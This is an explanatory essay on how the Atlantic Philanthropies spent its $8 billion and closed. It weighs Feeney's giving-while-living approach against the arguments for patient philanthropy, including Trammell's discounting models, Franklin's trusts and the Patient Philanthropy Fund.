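# Atlantic Philanthropies' spend-down and the case against patient philanthropy

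## How Atlantic Philanthropies gave away $8 billion and closed

A donor who has set money aside for charity can give it away soon, or invest it and give a larger sum later. The best-known example of giving soon is the Atlantic Philanthropies, a group of foundations that the American retailer Charles "Chuck" Feeney started in 1982. It gave away more than $8 billion and closed in September 2020. At the time, it was the largest foundation to have closed by deliberately spending all its money.

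Feeney's rule, known as giving while living, is that the rich should give their money away, and take part in the giving, during their lives. Atlantic became a limited-life foundation, one that plans to spend all its assets and close by a set date. People in the field call this spending down. Most large foundations are perpetual, meaning they keep the endowment and spend roughly what it earns. In the United States, that usually means the legal minimum of about 5 percent a year.

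The opposite view is patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money, possibly for decades or centuries, to do more good with it later. The economist Philip Trammell has argued for it, and much of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with money and time. The argument depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a donor marks down the value of future spending. That rate may include both the risk that the money will be lost or useless by the time anyone spends it and pure time preference, caring less about a benefit only because it comes later.

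### A secret foundation

Feeney came from a blue-collar Irish-Catholic family in New Jersey and went to Cornell University on the G.I. Bill. In 1960 he co-founded Duty Free Shoppers, a chain of airport shops that sold luxury goods and made its four owners very rich. The historian Benjamin Soskis writes in *The History of the Giving While Living Ethic* that Feeney liked making money but was uneasy about keeping it. Harvey Dale, a college friend who became Feeney's lawyer, introduced him to Andrew Carnegie's 1889 essay on the duties of the wealthy. Feeney hated explaining himself, so he gave people copies of the essay.

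On 1 March 1982 Feeney set up the Atlantic Foundation in Bermuda with $5 million, and Dale ran it. For three years it mostly passed money to Cornell while Dale worked out the legal details. On 23 November 1984 Feeney signed over to it his 38.75 percent of Duty Free Shoppers, together with his other businesses, and gave up any right to take them back. Because the company's shares had no public market, the gift's value could only be estimated, at between $500 million and $1 billion. Feeney was 53 and kept less than $5 million.

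Although Feeney is now known for giving early, most of his gift stayed in one private company for twelve years. The stake was hard to sell, and the foundation relied on the company's dividends for income. For about its first five years, it paid out less than the 5 percent that American law requires of private foundations.

Many recipients did not know where their money came from. Feeney disliked attention and feared a flood of requests, and the duty-free business depended on airport authorities not finding out how profitable their concessions were. IrishCentral reports that during these years Feeney brought his own photographer to events in his honour, with no film in the camera.

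The sale of the company ended the secrecy. In October 1996 Feeney and another owner, Alan Parker, agreed to sell their combined 58.75 percent to the French luxury group LVMH for $2.47 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Battle for control of duty free business*. Atlantic's part of that works out at about $1.63 billion, and it brought the endowment to $3.5 billion. Robert Miller, the co-founder who opposed the deal, sued to undo it. Court papers would have exposed the foundation, so Feeney told the *New York Times* himself in January 1997. (Some profiles put the sale in 1997 too. That was the year of the disclosure.)

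### Two decisions, seventeen years apart

The 1984 transfer did not require Atlantic to close. Feeney first proposed closing it to his board in October 1999, in a statement of about 200 words. Grants were expected to reach $400 million that year, a rate that would eventually use up the endowment. He suggested spending $450 million a year and closing in 20 to 30 years. The trustees agreed in principle but did not vote.

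Tony Proscio (2010) reconstructs what came next from board papers and interviews in *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies*, the first of seven reports he wrote for Duke University. John Healy, who succeeded Dale as chief executive in 2001, saw from the figures that the foundation was spending itself down without having decided to. He thought that grantees deserved to know and that the staff "can do the maths". At a workshop in January 2002, the board settled on a life of 15 to 18 years. Atlantic had by then granted about $2.5 billion and had about $4 billion left. Soskis calls the board's decision a formal commitment. Healy remembered it as a decision "with no formal resolution", though he treated it as fundamental in his next annual report.

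Journalists tend to treat the 2002 decision to close as the natural fulfilment of Feeney's 1984 commitment to giving while living. Soskis argues that the two decisions should be kept separate, and the history supports him. The first was personal, and grew out of Feeney's discomfort with his fortune and Carnegie's idea that people who are good at making money should use the same talent to give it away. Soskis finds three demands in it: hand the money over before death, take an active part in spending it, and encourage other rich people to do the same. Feeney came late to the third because he had long kept his giving secret.

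The second decision was about an institution, and Proscio found four reasons for it among the trustees. They worried that later boards would drift from the founder's purposes, which Feeney had never written down precisely. They thought perpetual foundations went stale (Dale's word was "sclerotic"). Feeney and some of the others wanted the pleasure of seeing results. Finally, a foundation that does not have to preserve its capital can make much bigger grants now, and Feeney believed that early money does more good. The idea goes back to Julius Rosenwald, the head of Sears, Roebuck, who distrusted perpetual endowments and in 1912 publicised his own gifts under the slogan "Give While You Live".

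Carnegie himself gave away some $350 million, but he found that interest kept replenishing his fortune, and in 1911 he put most of what remained into the Carnegie Corporation, a perpetual foundation. A patient philanthropist could go further by locking a fortune into a foundation at 53, as Feeney did, and letting it grow for two hundred years. A believer in patience can accept Feeney's original gift but has to reject the 2002 decision to spend it down.

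The two commitments also conflicted. From 2004 Feeney had his own grant budget, alongside four staff-run programmes (children and youth, ageing, population health, and reconciliation and human rights). His grants came to around a third of the total, and he routinely overspent. Closing on schedule required predictable budgets, which were hard to maintain while Feeney followed opportunities. In 2009 the arrangement broke down. Feeney thought the chief executive, Gara LaMarche, was committing too much to political advocacy and called for a halt to staff grants; the board suggested that Feeney fold his own budget into the common process. LaMarche resigned in 2011, Feeney left the board, and Christopher Oechsli, a long-time associate of Feeney's, took over.

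### What the money bought

According to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Atlantic by the Numbers*, the foundation gave the $8 billion in over 6,500 grants to nearly 2,500 grantees, an average of $1.2 million a grant. The work was concentrated in eight regions, according to the foundation's *Our Story*, and Ireland, South Africa, Australia and Vietnam were among the places that received the most attention. Theodora Lurie reports in *Operating for Limited Life*, Atlantic's own account of its closing, that more than $2.8 billion went to buildings and other capital projects. Soskis suspects that giving while living favors such projects. A building absorbs a lot of money, needs few foundation staff, and goes up while the donor can still visit it.

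Cornell received the most, nearly $1 billion, according to Forbes' *Former Billionaire Chuck Feeney, Philanthropist Who Pioneered Giving While Living, Has Died*. That total includes Atlantic's largest single grant, $350 million in December 2011 for a technology campus on Roosevelt Island in New York. Feeney made that grant without telling the board first.

Atlantic's work in Vietnam is a better example of the method. In the late 1990s Feeney read a short newspaper article about a small charity working there, travelled to the country, and asked the heads of hospitals and universities what they needed. A children's clinic needed renovating, universities wanted libraries, and there was a water purification project. Atlantic didn't write a strategy for the country until years later. By the end it had worked with the Vietnamese government to build hundreds of local health facilities, and its grantees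 had helped win a 2007 law requiring motorbike riders to wear helmets. Forbes puts Atlantic's giving for public health care in Vietnam at $270 million.

Atlantic's last big commitment, and its largest, was the Atlantic Fellows, seven linked fellowship programmes for people working on problems such as dementia, racial inequality and access to health care. The first opened in 2015. Oechsli, in *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off*, puts the total at more than $740 million. Universities and other hosts in Dublin, London, Melbourne, Bangkok and elsewhere run the programmes. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Our On-Going Legacy* counts more than 651 fellows from 68 countries. Atlantic had refused to last for ever, yet it used its final money on programmes meant to long outlive it. The money was "spent" in the sense that it had left Atlantic, but the programmes would still be using some of it well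 after 2020.

### Closing on schedule

Atlantic had less and less time to recover from investment losses, whereas a perpetual foundation can wait out a bad market. Its 2002 plan was to increase its giving to about $400 million a year, hold that level for ten years, make its last grants around 2016, and use the remaining time to finish payments. Assuming a 5.6 percent return, the board expected to spend nearly $7.5 billion more. But Atlantic held a lot of stock, and the market was falling when the trustees agreed to the plan. They soon had to cut the yearly budget. Grants after 2002 eventually totaled more than $5.5 billion.

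The safest option would have been index-linked bonds that matured as the grants fell due. Those yielded about 2 percent after inflation, against the nearly 6 percent that Atlantic expected from its portfolio. In 2003 the board chose a middle course, relying mainly on hedge funds in the hope of steady returns without the worst falls. Late in 2006 it approved the sale of all its remaining market holdings, worth close to $750 million, while prices were still climbing and some observers thought it too early. Proscio records that Atlantic lost 16 percent from peak to trough in the crisis of 2007–2009, while many similar institutions lost twice that. The sale spared Atlantic further losses it had little time to recover, but one well-timed sale is weak evidence for the strategy as a whole.

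Atlantic's own grantmaking was a more persistent problem. In 2005, after a run of unplanned grants, Healy and the investment staff told the board in a slide that there was "NOT MUCH" room for more.

In 2007 Dale, still a trustee, questioned whether Atlantic needed to sell everything by the closing date. He suggested that it could hold riskier, less liquid assets for a higher return and pass whatever remained to another institution that was able to wait. This was probably the closest anyone at Atlantic came to the patient position. One trustee called it "shadow perpetuity", and others doubted that most grantees could manage such assets, though Cornell perhaps could. Atlantic eventually did something similar on a small scale. It moved to cash during 2015 and 2016, but settled the last $120 million of the Roosevelt Island grant by giving Cornell its remaining private equity portfolio, worth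 close to $160 million. Cornell later paid back the difference. Atlantic also gave the University of California, San Francisco, an apartment complex.

Staff numbers peaked at 124 in 2010. (Forbes gives a peak of more than 300, which is roughly the total number of people who ever worked there.) They fell to 56 by the end of 2014, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Lessons Learned*, and to 21.5 by March 2018. *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014) describes employees who had begun to dread being told to leave. Managers responded by giving each person a "roadmap" with a projected last day, and by limiting departures to June and December. Severance pay rose with length of service. Departing staff could also apply for a fellowship, under which Atlantic paid most or all of their salary at an outside organisation for up to a year. Proscio found that staff were mostly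 relieved, partly because many of the departure dates were later than they had feared.

Leaving the grantees was harder. Atlantic had originally planned to taper off its funding. *Atlantic Philanthropies Lays Out Strategy for 2016 Wind Down* (ThinkAdvisor, 2012) reported that it still had $2.2 billion in July 2012, including $1.3 billion left to grant. Around then the board decided instead to end with "a bang, not a whimper", in Oechsli's words, by finishing its regular programmes early and putting the money this freed into a last round of large grants.

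Many final grants required recipients to raise matching money. Strong organisations did this easily but small ones struggled, so Atlantic relaxed the rule for some and dropped it for a few. It decided against endowing grantees because an endowment big enough to produce a useful income cost too much. Its exit hurt places with few other donors. "When you leave, you leave a much larger hole," the chief operating officer, David Sternlieb, told Lurie. Many grantees found new support or cut back, but The Atlantic Philanthropies' *A Foundation Confronts Its Final Priorities* also describes some that were struggling to find donors or having to merge.

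Late planning caused some of the trouble. Atlantic decided in 2002 to close but had no final grantmaking plan until 2012, with three chief executives in between. Oechsli thought this left too little time. In one case, Atlantic funded several Northern California organisations, which had never worked together, to prepare school students for health care jobs. It made the grants a few months before the officer responsible was due to leave, then paid out most of the five-year grants within 18 months. The project struggled from the start. Atlantic funded nearly all the detailed writing about its closure, including Soskis's history and the Duke reports, so admissions like this one are easier to trust than the praise around them.

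Atlantic made its last commitments in December 2016 but paid out some of the money, mainly for the fellowships, over the next few years. It gave a final $7 million to the Cornell Tradition, a student fellowship programme, to match its first grant of 1982, as Alliance magazine noted. On 14 September 2020, Feeney signed the foundation's dissolution papers in a Zoom meeting with the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Atlantic announced his death, at 92, on 9 October 2023.

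## The case for spending soon, and Atlantic's attempt to test it

Feeney (2011) joined the Giving Pledge in a letter to Bill Gates. Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett had launched the campaign the year before to persuade billionaires to commit at least half their fortunes to charity. Feeney had not joined earlier because he had nothing left to pledge. In the letter, he urged the other donors to start soon, arguing that well-chosen grants can have "greater value and impact today" than if donors delay them until "the needs are greater".

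Atlantic's later study of the question quoted that sentence but left out its last few words, which are the interesting part. Greater needs later would normally be a reason to wait, since a dollar does more good where the need is greater. Feeney's argument works if delay makes the needs grow, as when an epidemic spreads or a child falls behind at school. He presumably meant this, though the letter gives no evidence that most problems get worse with delay.

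In the letter, he also repeated his older reasons, that business skills carry over to philanthropy and that giving is a pleasure, both of which a donor can act on only while alive.

In *A Spend-out Approach to Philanthropy*, Atlantic's Colin McCrea made the institutional case for spending soon to a London conference. He used the Ford Foundation as an example of value drift, the change of an institution's aims over time. McCrea was delighted that the foundation now supports causes such as gay and lesbian rights, but he doubted that Henry Ford, a conservative, would have been.

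McCrea also argued that perpetual foundations set goals they cannot reach with their payouts. Atlantic then had about $3 billion left, and a perpetual foundation of that size, paying out 5 percent a year, would have about $150 million annually for all its work. Atlantic had already committed €200 million to a single effort to change how the Irish government funded university research, and the government followed with €1 billion. McCrea admitted that big bets could fail (Atlantic's spending on American immigration reform had achieved nothing so far) and that a closing date puts staff under pressure to spend unwisely.

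Gates is the most important convert to spending soon. Nix and Furlong reported for Bloomberg that his foundation's charter had called for it to close 20 years after his death. In May 2025 he moved the date to 31 December 2045. According to the foundation's *The road to 2045*, it will spend another $200 billion by then, twice what it spent in its first 25 years, to prevent the deaths of mothers and children, end deadly infectious diseases and reduce poverty. The Gates Foundation (2026) has since set its yearly budget at $9 billion.

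Gates (2025) credited "giving while living" with shaping his thinking, but his main reasons for the decision were the number of urgent problems and a belief that the foundation could reach its goals sooner than planned. The $200 billion includes money he has not yet handed over, and the total depends on how markets perform, since even the largest spend-down in history involves two decades of investing.

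Inside Philanthropy's *The Passing of Chuck Feeney Raises the Question* found no prominent signatory of the Giving Pledge other than Feeney who had given everything away. MacKenzie Scott came closest. By 2023 she had given over $14 billion and still had about $35 billion.

### A test for giving early

McCrea told his audience that "good today is better than good tomorrow", as though this were obvious. Atlantic eventually paid for a study of whether it was true. *Value, Time, and Time-Limited Philanthropy* (Proscio, 2017) begins by rejecting a bad argument for the claim.

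That argument came from two McKinsey consultants, Jansen and Katz (2002), who applied the time value of money to foundations in *For Nonprofits, Time is Money*. An investor prefers a dollar now to a dollar next year because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime. Jansen and Katz reasoned that society should likewise prefer a grant now to the same grant later. Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor, answered them a year later with *When Time Isn't Money* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

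Their model foundation starts with $1,000, earns 10 percent a year, spends 1 percent on administration and gives away 5 percent. Over 50 years its grants total $6,355. Discounted at 10 percent a year, however, those grants have a present value of only $830, so the foundation appears to destroy value by waiting. Klausner pointed out that the money also grows at 10 percent while it is invested, so the discounting merely undoes the growth. The missing $170 is the administrative costs. In Proscio's simpler version, a dollar invested at 10 percent becomes $4.18 after 15 years, and discounting that $4.18 at the same rate over the same period makes it worth exactly $1 today.

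Jansen and Katz also tried a discount rate of 15 percent, their estimate of the yearly social return on grants. Klausner objected that this assumes the return lasts for half a century, in which case a $100,000 scholarship fund would yield $108 million. Without that assumption, the discount is pure time preference. At 15 percent, feeding someone three meals a day for a year, 48 years from now, counts as much as serving one and a half meals today.

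Klausner's objection refutes McCrea's slogan but not Feeney's argument. Feeney argued that problems get worse, which is a reason to spend soon even for people who care just as much about future generations. To account for this, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review proposes giving each cause its own "issue discount rate", based on how the problem develops. Klausner accepted that spending soon is better for some causes, such as preserving open land and curing infectious diseases.

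With the discounting gone, a perpetual foundation has an obvious advantage. It may do less good each year, but it has unlimited years in which to do it. To see how a limited-life foundation could still win, Proscio divided the value of philanthropy into four elements:

- the direct outlay, or what the foundation puts in;
- the social value that the outlay buys directly, such as a student's education;
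- the ripple effects, such as the student's higher earnings and better-educated children;
- the durability of all this, since a building decays and a new government may reverse a reform.

A foundation that closes has to do better on the third element, and the fourth determines how long its advantage lasts. Proscio took his test from one of Atlantic's investment advisers, who said that spending soon is better if the social return "compounds at a higher rate than your financial assets would". He applied it to three Atlantic programmes, and called this a thought experiment because Atlantic had not chosen its grants by any such calculation. For the third programme, $32.8 million for nursing in South Africa, he lacked the data to estimate a return.

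### Parenting classes in Ireland

Atlantic put nearly €124 million into changing how the Irish state serves vulnerable children. The test covers one part of that work, a $5.3 million programme called Incredible Years. It teaches parents of young children with behavioural problems to set limits, solve problems and manage anger. The parents meet in groups of about 12 for two hours a week over 12 to 14 weeks.

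The evidence comes from a randomised trial, which *A cost-effectiveness analysis of the Incredible Years parenting programme* (O'Neill, McGilloway and colleagues, 2011) uses to estimate costs and benefits. The trial recruited 149 families in four disadvantaged urban areas. Every child had scored above a clinical threshold on a questionnaire in which parents rate 36 kinds of problem behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned families, in a two-to-one ratio, to take the course at once or wait six months. After dropouts, they compared 93 treated parents with 39 on the waiting list. At six months, 60 percent of children in the treated group had fallen below the threshold, against 35 percent in the waiting-list group.

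This is good evidence of a short-term improvement, although the parents doing the rating knew whether they had taken the course. The trial did not measure the 11 percent return that Atlantic's study reports, which O'Neill and colleagues calculated from assumptions about the children's later lives.

They estimated that it cost €2,784 to bring the average child below the threshold. They compared this with three savings to the state: €562 a year for four years, because the child needs less help from a special needs assistant; €6,839 in prison costs; and €6,250 in unemployment costs. They counted the last two as single sums when the child reaches 30. The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the discounted savings equal the cost, is 11 percent. About €13,000 of the €15,300 in savings arrives more than two decades after the trial, which followed families for six months.

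Under different assumptions, the return ranged from 4 percent, if the only benefit is less crime, to 25 percent. These figures leave out the costs of training and setting up the groups. They also leave out the benefits of higher earnings, better health and less harm to victims of crime, so the true return could well be higher. In a follow-up, *Reducing child conduct disordered behaviour and improving parent mental health*, McGilloway, NiMhaille and colleagues (2014) found that the children's gains had held at 12 months. By then the researchers had offered the course to the waiting-list families, so there was no control group.

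Proscio also muddles two of the figures. He presents €2,927 as the savings per child and compares it with a cost of €1,463 for delivering the course. In the original paper, €2,927 is the savings left after subtracting a larger cost, €2,784, using a 5 percent discount rate. He is more careful in his conclusion, noting that some well-run endowments have earned 11 percent, so the measured benefits alone make an "interesting, but not necessarily convincing" case for spending everything. The rest of the case depends on ripple effects that nobody measured.

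### School suspensions in the United States

The second case has much larger numbers and weaker evidence. Atlantic spent about $47 million on a campaign against "zero tolerance" policies, under which American schools suspended and expelled students for minor offences.

In research that Atlantic funded, Russell Rumberger and Daniel Losen found that students suspended in tenth grade were 12 percentage points less likely to graduate than others of similar family background and test scores. Using an earlier estimate that each dropout costs society nearly $528,000 over a lifetime, the researchers calculated that cutting the suspension rate by one percentage point would prevent 4,233 dropouts a year and save society $2.2 billion. If the one-point cut lasted 20 years, as Proscio assumed, the present value of the savings would be more than $27 billion, over 500 times what Atlantic spent.

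Each step in this calculation is open to question. The comparison is observational, and a student who gets suspended may differ from a classmate with the same test scores in ways that also lead to dropping out. The estimate leaves out any harm to other students if disruptive classmates stay in the room. The $47 million excludes what several foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mott and Open Society, spent on earlier research, and what others spent on local organising. The calculation also gives Atlantic all the credit for a change that the Obama administration and many local groups worked for.

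Proscio also sets the one-point cut beside a reported 20 percent fall in suspensions, which makes his assumption look very cautious. But the first figure is a change in percentage points, while the second is a relative change. If schools had been suspending 10 percent of their students, a 20 percent fall would be a cut of two points.

Even so, with a ratio of 500, the benefits would still be more than five times Atlantic's outlay if it deserved only 1 percent of the credit for a one-point cut. This assumes that the estimate of harm is roughly right and that the cut lasts.

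Proscio himself doubted that it would, and federal policy has since changed direction repeatedly. In 2014 the Education and Justice departments warned schools that racial disparities in discipline could violate civil rights law. The government withdrew that guidance in 2018 and issued something similar in 2023, according to the Council for Exceptional Children's *EO Requires Rewriting of School Discipline Policies*. In April 2025 President Trump rejected the approach again in an executive order, *Reinstating Common Sense School Discipline Policies* (White House, 2025), which called it a risk to children's safety. The order directs the Education Department to write new guidance, according to The Conference Board's *Executive Order on School Discipline*.

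States have more say over discipline than the federal government does, and some have kept their reforms. Fourteen changed their laws or regulations between 2010 and 2015. The Century Foundation's *Executive Order on School Discipline Could Roll Back Progress* notes that the order does not change civil rights law, but raises concerns about its effect on schools. A week after the order, the California Department of Education's *Update Regarding School Discipline Policies* (2025) defended the state's reforms. UC Law San Francisco (2025) reports that in July the Illinois education board again told schools to rely less on suspension and expulsion. The reforms have partly survived, but assuming 20 years of steady benefits was optimistic, since federal support lasted four years before it was first reversed.

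### Why a high return does not settle the timing

If both estimates are correct, the programmes were worth funding, but a patient donor can agree with that and still prefer to wait.

Klausner said that giving now is better if the benefits compound faster than the portfolio "in perpetuity". The adviser's version of the test dropped that last condition, which makes a large difference. Suppose a grant's benefits grow by 11 percent a year for 20 years and then stop growing. Each dollar becomes about $8.06 and stays there. A dollar in an endowment earning 5 percent a year keeps growing and overtakes the grant after about 43 years.

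Even this example makes Incredible Years look better than it should, because its 11 percent is an internal rate of return on savings that eventually end. For those savings to compound, the Irish government would have to reinvest them at a similar rate, or the children would have to pass their gains on to other people.

The same project may also still be available later. At €1,463 a family, €1 million pays for about 680 families to take the parenting course today. Invested for ten years at 5 percent above inflation, it would pay for about 1,110, if the cost of the course rose only with inflation. Each family benefits by the same amount in either case, so a higher return per family raises the value of both options by the same proportion and isn't a reason to prefer either. Giving now is better if the opportunity is disappearing, if the problem is growing, or if the early benefits spread fast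 enough to make up for the 430 families who would miss out. In his letter, Feeney relied on the second reason, that the problem is growing.

The case for urgency is stronger for school discipline. Atlantic's staff believed that a "policy window" had opened, a moment when public concern, workable proposals and political support coincide. They were probably right, since a less friendly administration took office in 2017. The reversals make the benefits look less durable, but they are also the best evidence that Atlantic could not have waited to spend the money.

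But an urgent opportunity is a reason to make one large grant quickly, and a perpetual foundation can do that too. Proscio concedes that all three programmes might have appealed equally to a perpetual funder, which would also have had the advantage of being able to carry on afterwards.

Atlantic had already learned the drawback of a deadline from Elev8, an American programme of community schools that it started soon after deciding to close. By 2008 its leaders doubted that Elev8 would meet its goals, and in some cases whether the goals were the right ones. A perpetual foundation could have started again, but Atlantic had less than ten years of grantmaking left. Proscio argues that Atlantic still corrected itself in time, by narrowing Elev8 to school discipline.

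That account is fair, but the rescue depended on a movement that other people had already started. The rescue also left only five or six years for the new campaign, although many researchers and advocates expect social change to take ten or more. When the federal government withdrew its guidance in 2018, Atlantic had already committed all its money and could not respond.

Proscio expected the nursing work in South Africa to last, partly because other donors without closing dates were staying on. Spending early can work very well in a field where another donor has chosen to be patient.

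### Feeney among the effective altruists

Effective altruists have written surprisingly little about Atlantic, given how much they have argued about when to give. The main discussion is an admiring obituary from October 2023, in which a member of the movement presents Feeney as a model of seriousness and suggests that his greatest effect may have been indirect, through the billionaires he encouraged to give.

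It also grants that cost-effectiveness did not guide Feeney's choices, which often followed personal ties, as with Cornell. This limits what Atlantic's record can prove to an effective altruist. A donor who picked causes differently might have done far more good with $8 billion, whether they gave it early or late, and the record can't separate the effect of giving early from the effect of what Feeney chose to fund.

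The obituary's most useful point is about why most billionaires who promise to give their money away die with much of it unspent. A few intend to, including those who follow Benjamin Franklin's example or the newer idea of patient philanthropy. Far more often, the obituary argues, they get distracted, lack ambition, won't delegate, or find that giving away a billion dollars carefully is very hard work. Feeney clearly did better than these donors, but it is much harder to say whether he did better than a donor who waits on purpose, with a plan for the money.

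## The case for investing and giving later

Philip Trammell concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that, under standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

The obvious attraction of giving later is compound growth. In an interview with Trammell for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) point out that $1,000 earning 5 percent a year becomes $17 million after 200 years. But doing good also gets more expensive as the world gets richer, so waiting helps only if investments grow faster than the cost of doing good.

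Trammell expects them to, because most people are impatient. Investors put off spending only if they expect a return, say 7 percent a year. If they were perfectly patient, that return would mean that a given amount of wellbeing costs about 7 percent more next year. But suppose they require 2 of those 7 percentage points only because they dislike waiting. Then the cost is rising by only 5 percent, and a donor who doesn't mind waiting can do 2 percent more good by investing for a year. This example comes from the forum post *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference").

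### How much to spend each year

A patient donor with no other funders to think about would still spend something every year, because the first dollars spent in any year do the most good. If benefits rise with the logarithm of spending, each doubling of a year's budget adds the same amount of good, and an extra dollar does half as much good in a year with twice the budget.

A dollar invested at return r grows to e^(rt) after t years, and a donor with discount rate δ multiplies the value of its benefits by e^(−δt). In the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another gains nothing, so e^((r−δ)t) ÷ c(t), where c(t) is spending in year t, must be the same in every year. Spending therefore grows at a rate of r − δ. To use exactly the money available, the donor must spend a share δ of the fund each year. This share does not depend on the return, because a higher return makes waiting more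 productive but also makes later budgets larger, and the two effects cancel.

A donor who has $1 billion, earns a 5 percent return and has a discount rate of 5 percent spends $50 million a year and keeps the fund the same size, roughly as a perpetual American foundation does. A donor with the same fund and return but a discount rate of 0.5 percent spends $5 million in the first year, lets the fund grow by about 4.5 percent a year, and overtakes the first donor's yearly giving after a little over 50 years. The patient donor's 0.5 percent accounts only for risk and includes no pure time preference.

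The logarithm matters a lot here. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a more general formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928:

share to spend each year = (r(η − 1) + δ) ÷ η

Here η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value, and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, sometimes uses η = 1.59. At that value the patient donor should spend about 2.2 percent a year, over four times as much as before, while the impatient donor still spends 5 percent.

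### Leaving the present to impatient donors

The case for waiting is much stronger when less patient donors fund the same cause. Suppose two donors each have $1 billion, earn 5 percent a year, and face benefits that rise with the logarithm of total spending. The impatient donor discounts future benefits at 5 percent a year and spends $50 million annually. The patient donor discounts them at 0.5 percent and wants total spending to be 0.5 percent of the combined $2 billion, or $10 million. The cause already receives five times that amount, so the patient donor's best response is to spend nothing until the combined funds reach $10 billion, about 45 years later, when 0.5 percent of the total equals the $50 million the other donor is spending.

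*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models this situation as a game between patient and impatient funders. In the simplest versions, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient funder spends nothing later. The impatient funder has a "first-mover advantage" because it has less reason to save for later years if it knows the patient funder will pay for them. The patient funder typically gains more from acting patiently, rather than spending at a higher discount rate, when it has a smaller share of the money. Governments and most donors are impatient by Trammell's standard, so a small patient donor may be in this position.

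In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell compared the idea to buying land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent of the price of buying the land outright, so someone willing to wait a century can have the land from then on for about 10 percent.

Trammell later gave a listener rough figures for how long to wait. A perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich but ordinarily impatient funder should start spending after about 50 years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait until the fund is a large fraction of the world's wealth, perhaps for a thousand years. He added that the fund would probably never grow that large, though he still thought the policy would maximise expected welfare. This policy is much harder to accept than the 50-year plan, because almost all its expected benefit comes from a very unlikely outcome.

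A patient donor can also spend early on a rare opportunity with very long-lasting effects. Trammell doubted that COVID-19 was such an opportunity. He expected most of the damage to occur within a few years, and governments and impatient donors are already willing to spend on such crises.

### Cash for the poor in fifty years

The 2025 forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies the argument to cash transfers. If benefits rise with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. Giving later is therefore better if the donor's investments grow faster than the recipients' incomes.

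The post assumes a return of 5.2 percent a year after inflation, which is what global shares have earned over the past 125 years. It assumes that incomes grow 2.62 percent a year, as the income at the 10th percentile of the world's population has since about 1990. Over 50 years, a gift would grow about 12.6 times and incomes about 3.6 times, so the gift would do about 3.5 times as much good as it would today. One commenter suggested subtracting a percentage point from the return for a 1 percent yearly risk of losing the money, which lowers the figure to about 2.1.

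The post's author later acknowledged that GiveWell sometimes assumes faster-diminishing benefits, the η of 1.59. This assumption changes the result more than the risk does, and under it a small gift would do only about 1.6 times as much good after 50 years. With the 1 percent risk included, waiting gains nothing. Both assumptions are reasonable, so the example is a weak argument for patience even on its own terms.

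### Franklin's trusts and a modern fund

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, tried something like this by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at low interest to young tradesmen. According to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*, the cities could spend about three quarters of the money on public works after a hundred years. They had to keep lending the rest for another century, when the restrictions would end.

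The money had grown to about $4.5 million in Boston and $520,000 in Philadelphia, according to *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990). The Philadelphia figure is probably the city's share alone, since Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* puts the total there at $2 million.

Sources disagree on how far this fell short. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares a combined $6.5 million with a forecast of $36 million. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, reports that Boston missed the target by nearly 33 percent and Philadelphia by almost 70 percent. The estimates probably differ because Franklin made his forecast in pounds, and a pound was worth about $4.44 in his day but less than $2 in 1990.

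Yenawine's forecast is roughly what a return of 5 percent a year would have produced, allowing for the payout halfway through. Boston earned a little over 4 percent, if that payout went as planned. Over two centuries, that difference of less than one percentage point a year reduced the final sum by about three quarters.

The cities also failed to keep lending to tradesmen, as Franklin had intended, and Carosa blames politicians for some of the poor growth. Still, in 1990 an advisory committee in Philadelphia wanted the money to help high school graduates learn a trade, and officials in Boston favoured training programmes. Franklin would probably have recognised the aim. His trusts did worse than he hoped, but they survived for 200 years.

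The best-known modern attempt is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, launched in 2021 by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the fund started with $1 million, from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and aimed for $100 million. Trammell, who sits on its management committee, expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding".

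According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund now has $3,249,320 invested in a global share index fund. It makes one small grant a year for practice. The last three were for $2,000, $2,600 and $5,393, with the largest going to METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The fund will become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. With no new donations and a 5 percent return, it would take about 70 years to reach that amount. Few donors have joined so far, and five years is far too short to test the idea.

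### Objections to waiting

The people a donor wants to help could invest the money themselves. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion in cash to poor people, who put it in an index fund at 7 percent and have $8.68 trillion after a century. If the donor invests the same money in the same fund, the sum is no larger, and the recipients have to wait for it. In practice, recipients would spend much of the cash on food or medicine, but Bouchard takes that as a sign that they need it now.

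Trammell replied under the post that people give too little weight to their own future and to their descendants. He argued that donors should do what is best for a family across generations, "which is to be more patient than they prefer". Another commenter pointed out that many of the future recipients have not been born, and that their grandparents would spend part of any money meant for them. A third replied that the grandparents matter too, and that a durable tin roof can return at least 19 percent a year to a poor household. The dispute is about whether a donor may overrule living people for the sake of later ones. Anyone who thinks a donor may not should reject this part of Trammell's case, whatever the market returns.

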